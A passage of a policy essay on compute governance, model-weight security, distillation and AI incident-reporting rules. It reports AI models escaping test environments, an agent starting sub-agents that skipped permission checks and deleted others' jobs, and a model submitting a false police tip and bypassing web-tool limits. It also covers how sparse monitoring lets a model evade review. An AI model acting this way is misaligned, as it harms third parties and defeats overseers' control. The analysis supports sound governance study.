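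Some sales to China are still possible. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how the Commerce Department reviews licence applications for certain chips. Under the revised policy, total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships for use in the United States, and filling Chinese orders must not use up factory capacity that would otherwise serve American customers. Congress may soon impose stricter limits. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported on 4 December that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence bill. The bills are not yet law, but one would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

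A company that can't buy chips can often rent them. For years, Chinese companies could generally use chips in countries such as Malaysia over the internet without breaking American rules. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 limits this. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, chips now need a licence if the supplier knows they will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. Cloud providers and their suppliers therefore have to check their customers' identity and ownership. The rule also adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there will pass chips on.

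"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 has about 16,000 units, so the threshold is about 750 H100s. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a reasonable figure for training, 750 chips would take nearly four years to train the model in the example, while 20,000 would take about 52 days. A Chinese company below the threshold can therefore do a lot with rented chips in any one data centre, but it can't train a leading model there.

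Buyers also smuggle chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports trade data consistent with more than $3 billion worth going to China through Malaysia. Over 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At roughly $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, $3 billion buys 75,000 chips. Together in one place, they could do the same training run in two weeks, though smuggled chips are probably spread out. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found further diversion in six months of government records and thinks its findings almost certainly understate the total.

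The Chip Security Act, another bill under negotiation as part of the defence package, would address smuggling by requiring a way to verify where exported chips are. One method is to have a server at a known place send the chip a message and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A quick enough reply to a server in Singapore would show that the chip is not in China, but a slow reply would prove little because networks are often slow.

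The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible". But Nvidia's representatives privately told Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said they never put this in writing. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the version a House committee passed in March would let the Commerce Department choose "periodic" inspections instead of electronic checks. If people could predict when an inspection would happen, they could move the evidence beforehand.

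### The case for indifference

Supporters of compute governance seldom explain why it should appeal both to people who think AI systems have goals and to people who don't. Their reasoning seems to be that it acts on the inputs to AI, not on anything inside the finished system. Those inputs drive what AI systems can do, which in turn drives the risk, whether the danger comes from people using the systems or from the systems themselves. On this reasoning, governing compute should reduce risk whether or not AI systems have goals.

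The claim about inputs is hard to dispute, because a chip's location and a customer's address don't depend on whether the software has goals. Sastry and colleagues also give reasons to act before a model is deployed, some of which apply even if AI systems have no goals. Thieves could steal a model and run it where no regulator would find it, and someone could use a model to design a pathogen and then share the design widely. They add that future models might pursue unintended goals and spread through networks like a computer worm. Rules that apply only when a company releases a product would come too late in each case.

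The other two steps are weaker. Compute has become a less reliable guide to capability than it was when legislators chose their thresholds. And even if capability drives risk, it also matters who has the capability, and the two pictures differ on that.

### How well compute tracks capability

Compute has grown along with capability. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and the largest run in its published summary, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, fifty times the EU's threshold. At that rate, a leading developer would go from the threshold to fifty times above it in under two and a half years. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models that are far from the frontier.

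The same line can also miss dangerous models, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for training. Suppose they cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. The model in the example needs 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations now. An equally able model would need 1.2 × 10²⁵ a year later and 4 × 10²⁴ the year after that, below every threshold in the table, although it could do just as much harm. Regulators could lower the line each year to keep up, but they would then catch more and more university projects and small companies. Sastry and colleagues warn that a narrow system trained with little compute might also have dangerous capabilities. The revoked American order had a separate line, a thousand times lower, for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

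Training compute also excludes the compute used to run the model. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, or 8 × 10¹¹ operations for the example model. Using all 100 million tokens that AISI allowed on The Last Ones, its simulated network attack, would take 8 × 10¹⁹ operations, about one part in 450,000 of the model's training compute. A reporting rule based on training compute would therefore not distinguish between a model that gives one quick answer and the same model working on a break-in for many hours.

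The limit on rented chips has the same weakness. The 750 H100s that would need nearly four years to train the model could produce 100 million tokens in less than five minutes if they ran as efficiently as in training. Generating text is usually less efficient, but even at a tenth of the speed the chips would take under an hour. The limit would hold back a company trying to train a rival to the leading models but would barely slow a group of hackers.

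But run-time compute also makes chips important in a new way. The hardware that trained the example model could instead have produced about 45 trillion tokens, again assuming the same efficiency as in training, enough for 450,000 attempts at that simulated attack. Running very large numbers of AI agents takes many chips, whether the agents are following a criminal's instructions or pursuing their own goals. Rules based on chip counts are therefore more durable than rules based on counts of training operations, at least against harms that require large numbers of agents.

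They aren't fully durable, though. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power therefore supported about 77% more agent work than a year before, so a fixed limit of 12 million units would become considerably looser each year. The cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has changed even faster, falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. If the bottom of that range applied to GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks on Zero Energy, the cost of a run would fall from $168 to about $19 in a year.

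The largest projects haven't become harder to detect. The capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, while the capacity added worldwide each quarter doubles about every nine months. Frontier companies still want enormous sites, which are easy to see. Compute therefore remains a good guide to who could build the next leading model, though it is a poor guide to who could misuse the most recent one.

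This may be tolerable to someone who holds the agentic picture, because they usually expect the first system able to escape control to come from a company with a very large number of chips. But someone mainly worried about misuse has to consider everyone who can run last year's model, and export controls do nothing about a model that anyone can download. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026, and by six to seven months in cyber capabilities on a measure from October.

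### Fewer hands

Narayanan and Kapoor have a different objection, which would apply even if compute tracked capability perfectly. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute discusses *nonproliferation*, meaning policy that limits how many actors can obtain powerful AI, in which they include chip export controls, licences to build models and bans on open weights. They accept that nonproliferation is appealing and possibly necessary if AI is going to be a superintelligence, since governments could watch a handful of developers, but they think it makes matters worse if AI is normal technology. Fewer companies would compete, and fewer researchers would have the deep access that safety work requires. Many products would depend on the same few models, so one flaw would expose all of them, as when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A society that relied on keeping AI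 scarce would also be unprepared when somebody leaked the weights or found a cheaper way to train.

Having fewer developers reduces the risk that one of them loses control of a system, but raises the risk that flaws expose a large share of users at once. Suppose each developer has an independent 2% chance of building a system that escapes its control. The chance that at least one does so is about 10% with five developers and about 33% with twenty. Now suppose that thousands of businesses use AI models, that the developers share this market equally, and that each developer's model has an independent 10% chance of a flaw. The chance that at least half the businesses are exposed at once is 19% with two developers and below one in 100,000 with twenty.

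The calculation supports Narayanan and Kapoor less than it may seem to. The average share of businesses exposed is 10% in both cases, so having more developers only prevents everyone from failing together. Even that requires the developers' flaws to be independent, and developers who copy one another's methods will share some. Misuse can also follow the pattern of the escape example, because an attacker needs only one developer with poor safeguards, and a group of twenty is more likely to include one. Someone who regards AI as a tool may therefore still see some reason for restriction. To reject restriction, they also need to believe that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Narayanan and Kapoor believe this about finding software vulnerabilities, because earlier automated tools were freely available and became a standard part of defence.

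They have since separated chip controls from the policies they most dislike. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a May 2026 essay for the Knight Institute, they call American export controls "a modest intervention", of a kind that countries routinely use to protect a lead, and say that reasonable people can disagree about where to draw the line. They still think the controls do little to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading, which would require governments to restrict open models and perhaps even paid access to capable ones. Those restrictions would have to tighten as training became cheaper, and a single breakthrough in cheap training could make them ineffective.

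The essay lists three signs of an extraordinary measure: it acts before there is evidence of harm, it burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm, and it bypasses the normal processes of government. A reporting threshold is fairly ordinary by this test because, although it is precautionary, it puts little burden on a large company. The November rule on rented chips is less so, because it restricts ordinary Chinese companies along with the Chinese military and took effect the day it was published, with 60 days for public comment afterwards.

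Horowitz and Kahn (2025) support the view that restriction is brittle, arguing in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium. Chips come closest, but people smuggle them, better algorithms partly replace them, and export controls give China a strong reason to build its own chip industry. If that industry succeeds, the controls will have helped end the concentration of supply they depend on. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that the controls only delay competitors, and that governments should decide how to use the time.

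### What a few months are worth

Most of these writers agree that restricting chips gains time, but the value of that time depends on what one expects from AI. Horowitz and Kahn observe that even an old nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. On that view, a country that arrives six months later loses roughly six months of benefits. They allow that superintelligence might be different if the first country to have it gained a lasting advantage. People who expect this will think six months could be decisive, while those who expect AI to spread slowly through ordinary businesses will think it trivial.

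However, accepting the agentic picture doesn't by itself make export controls valuable. The controls determine where chips go, but may not reduce the world's total by much. The American rule of January 2026, for example, includes a condition on factory capacity so that sales to China don't leave American customers short. Controls on China don't protect against a misaligned system built in America, and if an American company is as likely as a Chinese one to lose control of its system, moving chips from China to America doesn't make anyone safer. The controls would help only if the leading companies used their lead to slow down and take more care, but a lead could just as well encourage them to hurry.

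Both camps can also want more time because it helps defenders. Narayanan and Kapoor think testing models before release could help if it gave defenders longer to prepare for new capabilities. They argue that if restrictions gain only a few months, the urgent task is to use that time to make hospitals, schools and power grids harder to attack.

Another reply to them is that governments need time to prepare. *Radical Optionality*, which argues for building up government capacity before AI transforms society, points out that the necessary institutions take years to create. A government that waited for proof of an extraordinary danger would lack the staff, data and legal powers to respond. This is a good argument for learning how to count chips and read reports, but it less clearly supports using that knowledge to restrict anyone now. Narayanan and Kapoor would also ask where the restrictions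 would stop, because each advance in AI would be a reason for more.

Policy isn't the only cause of concentration. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Reporting rules that apply only to companies of that size hardly make the market more concentrated, and may help a government notice if one of them is gaining too much power, a danger Narayanan and Kapoor take seriously. Licences that only such companies could afford would make the concentration worse.

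### Reporting and restriction

Rules that only provide information help whether or not AI systems have goals. Narayanan and Kapoor include transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems among their no-regret policies, and someone who fears losing control of AI has at least as much reason to want them. The drawbacks are real but fairly small. Sastry and colleagues mention the loss of privacy and the leaking of commercial secrets, and they recommend exempting small-scale computing.

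The two pictures differ more on how much priority such rules deserve. On the agentic picture, a system could be dangerous before its release, when nobody outside the company has seen it. A report that the company has begun an enormous training run may be a government's first notice of such a system. On the non-agentic picture, the size of a training run is a poor guide to the likely harm. Narayanan and Kapoor complain of a "striking dearth" of knowledge about how attackers really use AI, and they would probably prefer that officials spend their time studying this.

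The two views also require different reporting. Someone worried about misalignment wants to know about models that a company uses only internally and how much compute goes into having AI systems improve other AI systems, while someone worried about institutions wants to know which hospitals and banks depend on a model and what they use it for. One law can collect both kinds of information with little extra work. The EU's AI Act partly does this, since the Commission can apply the stricter rules to a model for reasons other than training compute, including how many businesses use it.

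Restrictions can't be combined so easily, because a government either lets a company have the chips or doesn't. Licences that kept training to a few developers would be useful if the agentic picture is right and probably harmful if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, so whether they help at all depends on who is right. Export controls would do less harm than licences on the non-agentic picture, but they do less good on either picture than their prominence suggests. They don't stop criminals from using models that are a few months old or make the leading companies' own systems safer. The best arguments for them concern military and economic competition with China, and don't depend on any view about machine agency.

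Location verification falls between reporting and restriction. A ping reveals a chip's location, not what it computes, but the main reason to collect that location is to enforce a restriction. Someone who doubts the restriction might still want the mechanism, because it could be difficult to add to chips already in use. They would then have good reason to insist that the law limit it to reporting location, so that a later government couldn't quietly extend it to switching chips off.

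## Does securing model weights make sense on both pictures?

Someone who can't get enough chips to train a leading model might steal one that another company has trained. The example model from the compute calculations needs thousands of H100s to train, but its 400 billion weights, at two bytes each, take up only 800 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Sixteen H100s have enough memory to run it.

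### What a thief gains

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explains that stealing a model's weights avoids almost all the expense of developing it. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. A thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal, and computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than $0.005 per thousand tokens. At that rate, the 100 million tokens that AISI allowed for its simulated network attack would cost under $500.

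The thief also escapes the safeguards. Many of these are separate programs on the developer's servers that screen requests and answers and flag suspicious accounts, and a thief wouldn't install them. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentator's summary on ai.rud.is, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights, but Fable 5 has broader filters around it. Anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore have Mythos 5. Other safeguards are trained into the weights, such as refusing certain requests, but further training can undo them.

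A developer can't take back a stolen copy of the weights. By RAND's count, a model that was then among the best has leaked for good at least once and perhaps twice. RAND cites leaks from Meta and the French company Mistral.

### Five levels of security

RAND interviewed 32 experts from governments, security firms and AI companies and used their advice to define five security levels (SLs). Each level corresponds to a more capable kind of attacker and includes all the measures of the levels below it.

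| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access controls, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, a record of every copy, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Far fewer people with access, software that hinders copying, a programme against insider threats |
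| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption of the weights during use |
| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access, very few trusted suppliers |

RAND sorts 38 ways to steal weights into nine categories, from software flaws to bribery, and strength in one category doesn't make up for weakness in another. Suppose the defences in each category independently have a 95% chance of holding against a given attacker. Then all nine hold only 63% of the time, and making one of them perfect raises this to just 66%. Making an attacker get through several defences in a row helps more, so RAND asks for two independent layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

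The experts largely agreed about the lower levels but not about the higher ones. Some thought SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about limits on outgoing data. At one gigabit per second, a thief could copy the example model's weights out of a data centre in under two hours. A cap of one megabyte per second would make this take more than nine days, giving staff time to notice. Some experts considered such caps extremely useful and nearly painless, while others thought they would fail to stop thieves and would severely harm legitimate use.

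In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible. It thought the necessary measures might take about five years to develop and would probably require help from national security agencies.

### Where developers stand

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company began applying a stricter standard, ASL-3, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic narrowed the standard that same month, from excluding only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" to excluding every sophisticated insider and every state-compromised insider.

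Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 described its ASL-3 security standard as protecting against most attackers outside governments, including criminals, activists and corporate spies. The standard did not cover state programmes that target the company specifically, about ten other groups with state-level resources, or insiders with continuing access to systems that process weights. ASL-3 falls somewhat short of RAND's SL3 because it does not aim to stop sophisticated insiders. The company's 2026 policy recommends the higher SL4 for the industry as a whole and advises companies to guard against insiders, including the chief executive, as thezvi noted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

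According to ai.rud.is, state attackers were still out of scope in August 2026, when Anthropic added that no frontier developer could yet stop them. In *Security*, an undated talk on data centres and weights, the speaker guessed that most leading companies were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, and that a few had perhaps begun on SL4, while noting that companies don't publish this information. A determined state could therefore probably steal a leading model's weights today. *Securing AI from exfiltration* describes a task force that is trying to make SL5 a standard that companies could adopt.

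### The model as an insider

RAND defined its security levels with human thieves in mind. The agentic picture adds another reason to secure weights, because a misaligned system could itself get its weights out of its developer's control, and nobody could then reliably correct it or switch it off.

Anthropic gives both reasons for securing weights. In February, it listed weight security among its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, and in August, among the measures that could block a misaligned model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists the theft of weights and "our own models hacking out of Anthropic systems" as separate risks. The second risk had become more plausible over the summer, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had used a previously unknown flaw to escape a sealed test environment. Anthropic does not describe any case of a model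 taking its weights with it.

A security team that worries only about outside thieves teaches staff to recognise fraudulent emails, gives them hardware keys and guards the building. These measures don't constrain a model that already runs on the machines holding its weights and helps write the code that manages them. If the model might act against the company, the team has to treat it as a possible insider threat and limit what AI agents can access. It also has to change some ordinary controls. Anthropic requires a second employee to approve access to weights, but a rule like this would add little protection if one AI agent made the request and another copy of the same model approved it.

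Monitoring has to change too. ai.rud.is reports that in August, Anthropic's monitors checked a random 0.2% of one broad category of internal traffic. That is enough to estimate how often a tool misbehaves over millions of requests. But a single harmful request has only a 1 in 500 chance of being reviewed, and a model would have to make about 350 of them before the monitors had an even chance of seeing one. Anthropic has since extended its monitoring to most internal use of AI agents. It also left certain weaknesses in its monitoring out of the public report, partly to keep them out of training data. It would have less reason to care what its models learned about its monitoring if it feared only human intruders.

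Securing weights takes staff and time away from other work. From April 2026, Anthropic reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to weights, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. In November it delayed its next training run, partly to improve security, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Much of this work also protects against ordinary thieves, so one can't tell how much of it is due to distrust of the models.

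Someone who thinks AI systems have no goals may still want many of these restrictions. An outsider can turn an AI agent against its owner by hiding instructions in a document the agent reads, whether or not the agent has goals of its own. Agents also make mistakes. ai.rud.is describes a case in which an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led it to start further agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Nobody was monitoring these agents, and staff learned of them only because of the deletions. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this.

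Both pictures support tight permissions for AI agents, but they differ on how far to go when no outsider is involved. If the danger comes from hidden instructions and accidents, a company can concentrate on filtering what its agents read and keeping backups. If a model might have aims of its own, the company must also watch agents that have read nothing suspicious and appear to be doing their jobs well.

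### Should weights be scarce?

Securing a model's weights makes sense only if access to them should be restricted. RAND takes no position on which models those are, but points out that guarding a copy of a model anyone can download benefits nobody.

People who favour open release think many models should be widely available. Open weights help competition and make power less concentrated. They also let researchers look inside a model, as Sheshadri and colleagues did with Llama, and Cammarata did with Qwen. Defenders can run an open model on their own machines, so they don't have to send details of their weaknesses to another company.

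Opponents reply that publishing the weights gives every criminal what a thief would get, and can't be undone. They can add that defenders don't need the weights. Anthropic gave invited organisations access to Mythos 5 through Project Glasswing, an effort to secure critical software, without releasing the model generally. But under that arrangement one company decides who counts as a defender, and a small hospital is less likely to be invited than a large software firm.

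Open release looks worse on the agentic picture, because publishing a misaligned model puts it beyond its developer's control, as an escape would. Outsiders with the weights might find the misalignment, but by then the developer couldn't correct every copy. A developer could let outside auditors study the weights on its own secure machines before any release, though far fewer people would then examine them.

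One can favour open release for most models and still want companies to secure the weights of the most capable few. Narayanan and Kapoor's objections to nonproliferation are also objections to government restrictions, and a company that secures its own weights doesn't stop another from publishing. But a law that demanded SL3 for every model above a compute threshold would ban open release above that threshold, because published weights can't meet any security standard. So on the non-agentic picture, voluntary weight security is probably beneficial, but a broad mandate could easily do more harm than good.

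Foreign developers limit what either policy can achieve. Most of the leading Chinese models that outsiders know about have open weights, as *Securing AI from exfiltration* notes, so an American rule would not make models of that quality scarce.

### Copying a model without stealing it

A rival can also copy much of a model's ability by asking it questions. In *distillation*, a developer collects answers from a strong "teacher" model and trains a weaker "student" model on them. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Reuters found this case in a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). An earlier Reuters review found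 that military researchers had done the same with American models (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026).

Even perfect protection of the weights wouldn't prevent distillation. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it gathers at least roughly 10,000 transcripts and they improve a model at high-risk tasks. At 10,000 tokens per transcript and about four bytes per token, the collection would be about 400 megabytes, 1/2,000 the size of the example model's weights. It would also leave through the interface that serves paying customers, so a limit on outgoing data wouldn't reveal it.

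In September 2026, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of using distillation to extract billions of tokens over millions of exchanges, partly through resellers that hid who was asking. The agencies accept that distillation is generally a legitimate technique, but they call it the "critical core" of these companies' development. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry replied that distillation is a neutral technique that American companies also use, and accused Washington of a double standard.

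The agencies write in the advisory that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek used models including Claude Sonnet 4.5 to train its R1 and V3 models. But Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 only in late September 2025, about eight months after DeepSeek released R1. DeepSeek later updated both models, which may explain part of the discrepancy. Even so, the advisory is weak evidence about how the original R1 became so good.

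AsiaOne also reports disagreement about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. An American official said Washington considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Distillation isn't illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to train competitors. It can't reproduce everything a leading model can do, or remove the need for advanced chips. Blocking distillation would keep the strongest capabilities scarce for noticeably longer if the official is right, but would gain little time if the other two are.

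The agencies advise American companies to share information about suspicious accounts and to subtly alter their answers to those accounts so the answers are less useful for training. Anthropic shortens or paraphrases some of the reasoning Fable 5 shows users. In its tests, this clearly reduced what other models learned about coding and cyberattacks, but the results for biology were mixed. The company doesn't consider the defence highly robust yet.

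Distillation and open models make weight security a lower priority for someone mainly worried about misuse, because criminals may soon get similar capabilities without stealing anything. Distillation matters less to someone worried about a misaligned system escaping, because a student model trained on a teacher's selected answers is a different system and needn't share the teacher's aims. That person would still give weight security high priority, even if rivals had copied most of the model's capabilities.

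According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic expects that blocking distillation and checking customers more strictly will make stealing weights more attractive. A company that succeeds in blocking distillation will therefore need better security for its weights.

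## Can incident reporting rules avoid taking a side on agency?

When a thief copies a model's weights, or an AI agent deletes other people's work, the company concerned is usually the first to know and may be the only one. Incident reporting rules require it to tell an authority. Drafters of these rules must define an incident, either by the harm done or by what the AI system did. Definitions based on what the system did tend to use words like "deceive" and "escape", which seem to assume that the system is an agent.

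### What the reports are for

One purpose of incident reporting is learning. In July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment, Anthropic began reviewing its own transcripts and discovered the break-ins by Claude models. These dates come from a letter to Anthropic from members of Congress, published by the Office of Rep. Casar. The letter also illustrates a second purpose, accountability. In it, the members complain that the earliest break-in, in April, went unnoticed for roughly three months and that Anthropic had withheld information. A third purpose is early warning, so that an authority can alert others before they have the same accident.

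Supporters of California's SB 53 emphasise different purposes. Brookings describes the law as a way to gather evidence for later regulation without halting the technology's development, while an analysis for the California State Assembly describes transparency as a means to both safety and accountability. None of these purposes depends on whether AI has goals, which helps explain why people on both sides of that question support transparency. Incident reports would supply some of the knowledge about attackers that Narayanan and Kapoor find lacking. People who fear misaligned agents want to hear about misbehaviour while the systems are still too weak to do much damage.

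### What the rules count as an incident

SB 53 applies to developers of general-purpose models above its compute threshold. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), they must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Any of these counts:

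- Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without permission, and death or injury results.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes true. This means, roughly, that a model contributes to one event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage, by helping with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime unsupervised, or by evading control.
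- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model "uses deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour don't count.

Only deception must be reported before anyone is harmed. If a foreign state stole a leading model's weights, California's rule on weights would require the developer to report the theft only if someone was hurt.

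New York's RAISE Act, as amended, follows California's definitions closely but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The bill that legislators first passed in 2025 went further and covered a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", if this was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" by its results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers of high-risk AI systems must report such incidents to national authorities. But *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that AI agents don't necessarily count as high-risk. The EU has also postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August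 2028, depending on the type of system. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models report to the EU's AI Office instead. A voluntary Code of Practice sets deadlines for their reports and adds serious cybersecurity breaches to the incidents covered, including a model copying its own weights out of the developer's control.

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, published a common reporting framework in 2025 to make reports from different countries comparable. Countries don't have to use the framework, but seven of its 29 items are mandatory for anyone who does. The OECD defines an AI incident by the harm it causes, and calls events that could plausibly lead to harm AI hazards.

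| Rule | Who reports | Triggers that require harm | Triggers based on conduct | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Injury after weight theft or loss of control; catastrophe | Deceiving the developer to subvert its controls | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Much as in California | Much as in California | 72 hours |
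| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious harm to people, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment | None | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories with the most capable general-purpose models | The same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | A model copying out its own weights, treated as a breach | 2 to 15 days; 5 for a cybersecurity breach |
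| OECD framework | Anyone, voluntarily | Harm to people, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment | None, though hazards need no actual harm | None |

Under California's SB 53, "loss of control" is reportable only if it results in death or injury, although the phrase sounds like a description of conduct. The law does not define "loss of control" or "deceptive techniques".

### A false tip to the police

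On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was taking part in an automated test that required it to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page had a form for tips about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page, left the name and contact fields blank, and submitted the form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the page contained no description of a perpetrator.

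The email announcing the tip went to a spam folder, and no detective saw it. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, told the police on 7 October and published its account two days later. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the tip with other sensitive forms that Claude should not have submitted. It also describes Claude exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, accessing data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get around limits on its web tool. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the break-ins it had reported earlier.

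One can read the tip as a software error. Anthropic says the model seems only to have been producing example content. In a related test, Claude expected a further confirmation page and so several times submitted a form it should have left unsent. The invented "description" also suggests imitation. A system that continues text in the most likely way would fill in a witness form with what witnesses usually write, whether or not anything on the page matched it. On this reading the remedy is technical, such as a browser that blocks submissions during tests.

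It also looks like negligence by the operator. Anthropic sent a model to randomly chosen live websites with instructions that forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything "destructive", but didn't forbid submitting forms. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) explain in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that legal responsibility for a machine's failure usually depends on what people could foresee and what precautions they took. Someone could surely have foreseen that a random website might have a form. Similarly, Chan reported that after the earlier break-ins, an expert named Gan told the Associated Press that nobody should be surprised when an AI given a goal and a free choice of methods goes beyond what people intended.

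Reed and colleagues distinguish between choosing a goal, which they reserve for the human user, and choosing how to reach it, which the user leaves to the AI. The Philadelphia test blurs this distinction because Anthropic had also asked the model to invent the tasks. "The user set the goal" is therefore a less complete answer than usual, though this doesn't show that the model had lasting aims.

A third reading is that an agent worked around a restriction. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that most of the reported behaviours are "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and gets round a restriction instead of stopping. This explanation fits the tip badly, although Novaknown applies it there too. No instruction ruled out submitting a form, and the model arguably kept to the rule about personal data by leaving the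 name and contact fields blank. The link-shortening case is a much better example of persistence.

None of the rules in the table would clearly have required a report. California's law doesn't clearly apply because nobody was hurt, and the model misled the police without subverting Anthropic's own controls. Haiku 4.5 may also have used too little training compute to count as a frontier model, in which case the law only encourages reports. New York's rule doesn't take effect until January 2027 and would probably lead to the same result. Under the bill that New York's legislators first passed, lawyers could have argued over whether a task the model invented at Anthropic's request was "at the request of a user", but one bad tip is hardly evidence of a greater risk of mass harm.

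The EU's definition requires a serious result. If something similar had happened in Europe and led police to arrest an innocent resident of the street, that would arguably have been a breach of fundamental rights. Even then, the provider of a general-purpose model used in a test might not have had to report it under the high-risk rules. The OECD's categories fit best. A false tip could plausibly lead to harm, so it could count as a hazard, but reporting it would be voluntary.

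The deadlines wouldn't have helped much either, because they start at discovery, and 72 of the 81 days between the tip and the call to the police had passed before Anthropic discovered anything. If Anthropic had owed California a report, it would have had 15 days from the discovery on 28 September, until 13 October. New York's 72 hours would have run out on 1 October. A report to California would also have gone to the emergency office, which keeps such reports out of public records and publishes only anonymised totals.

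### Near misses

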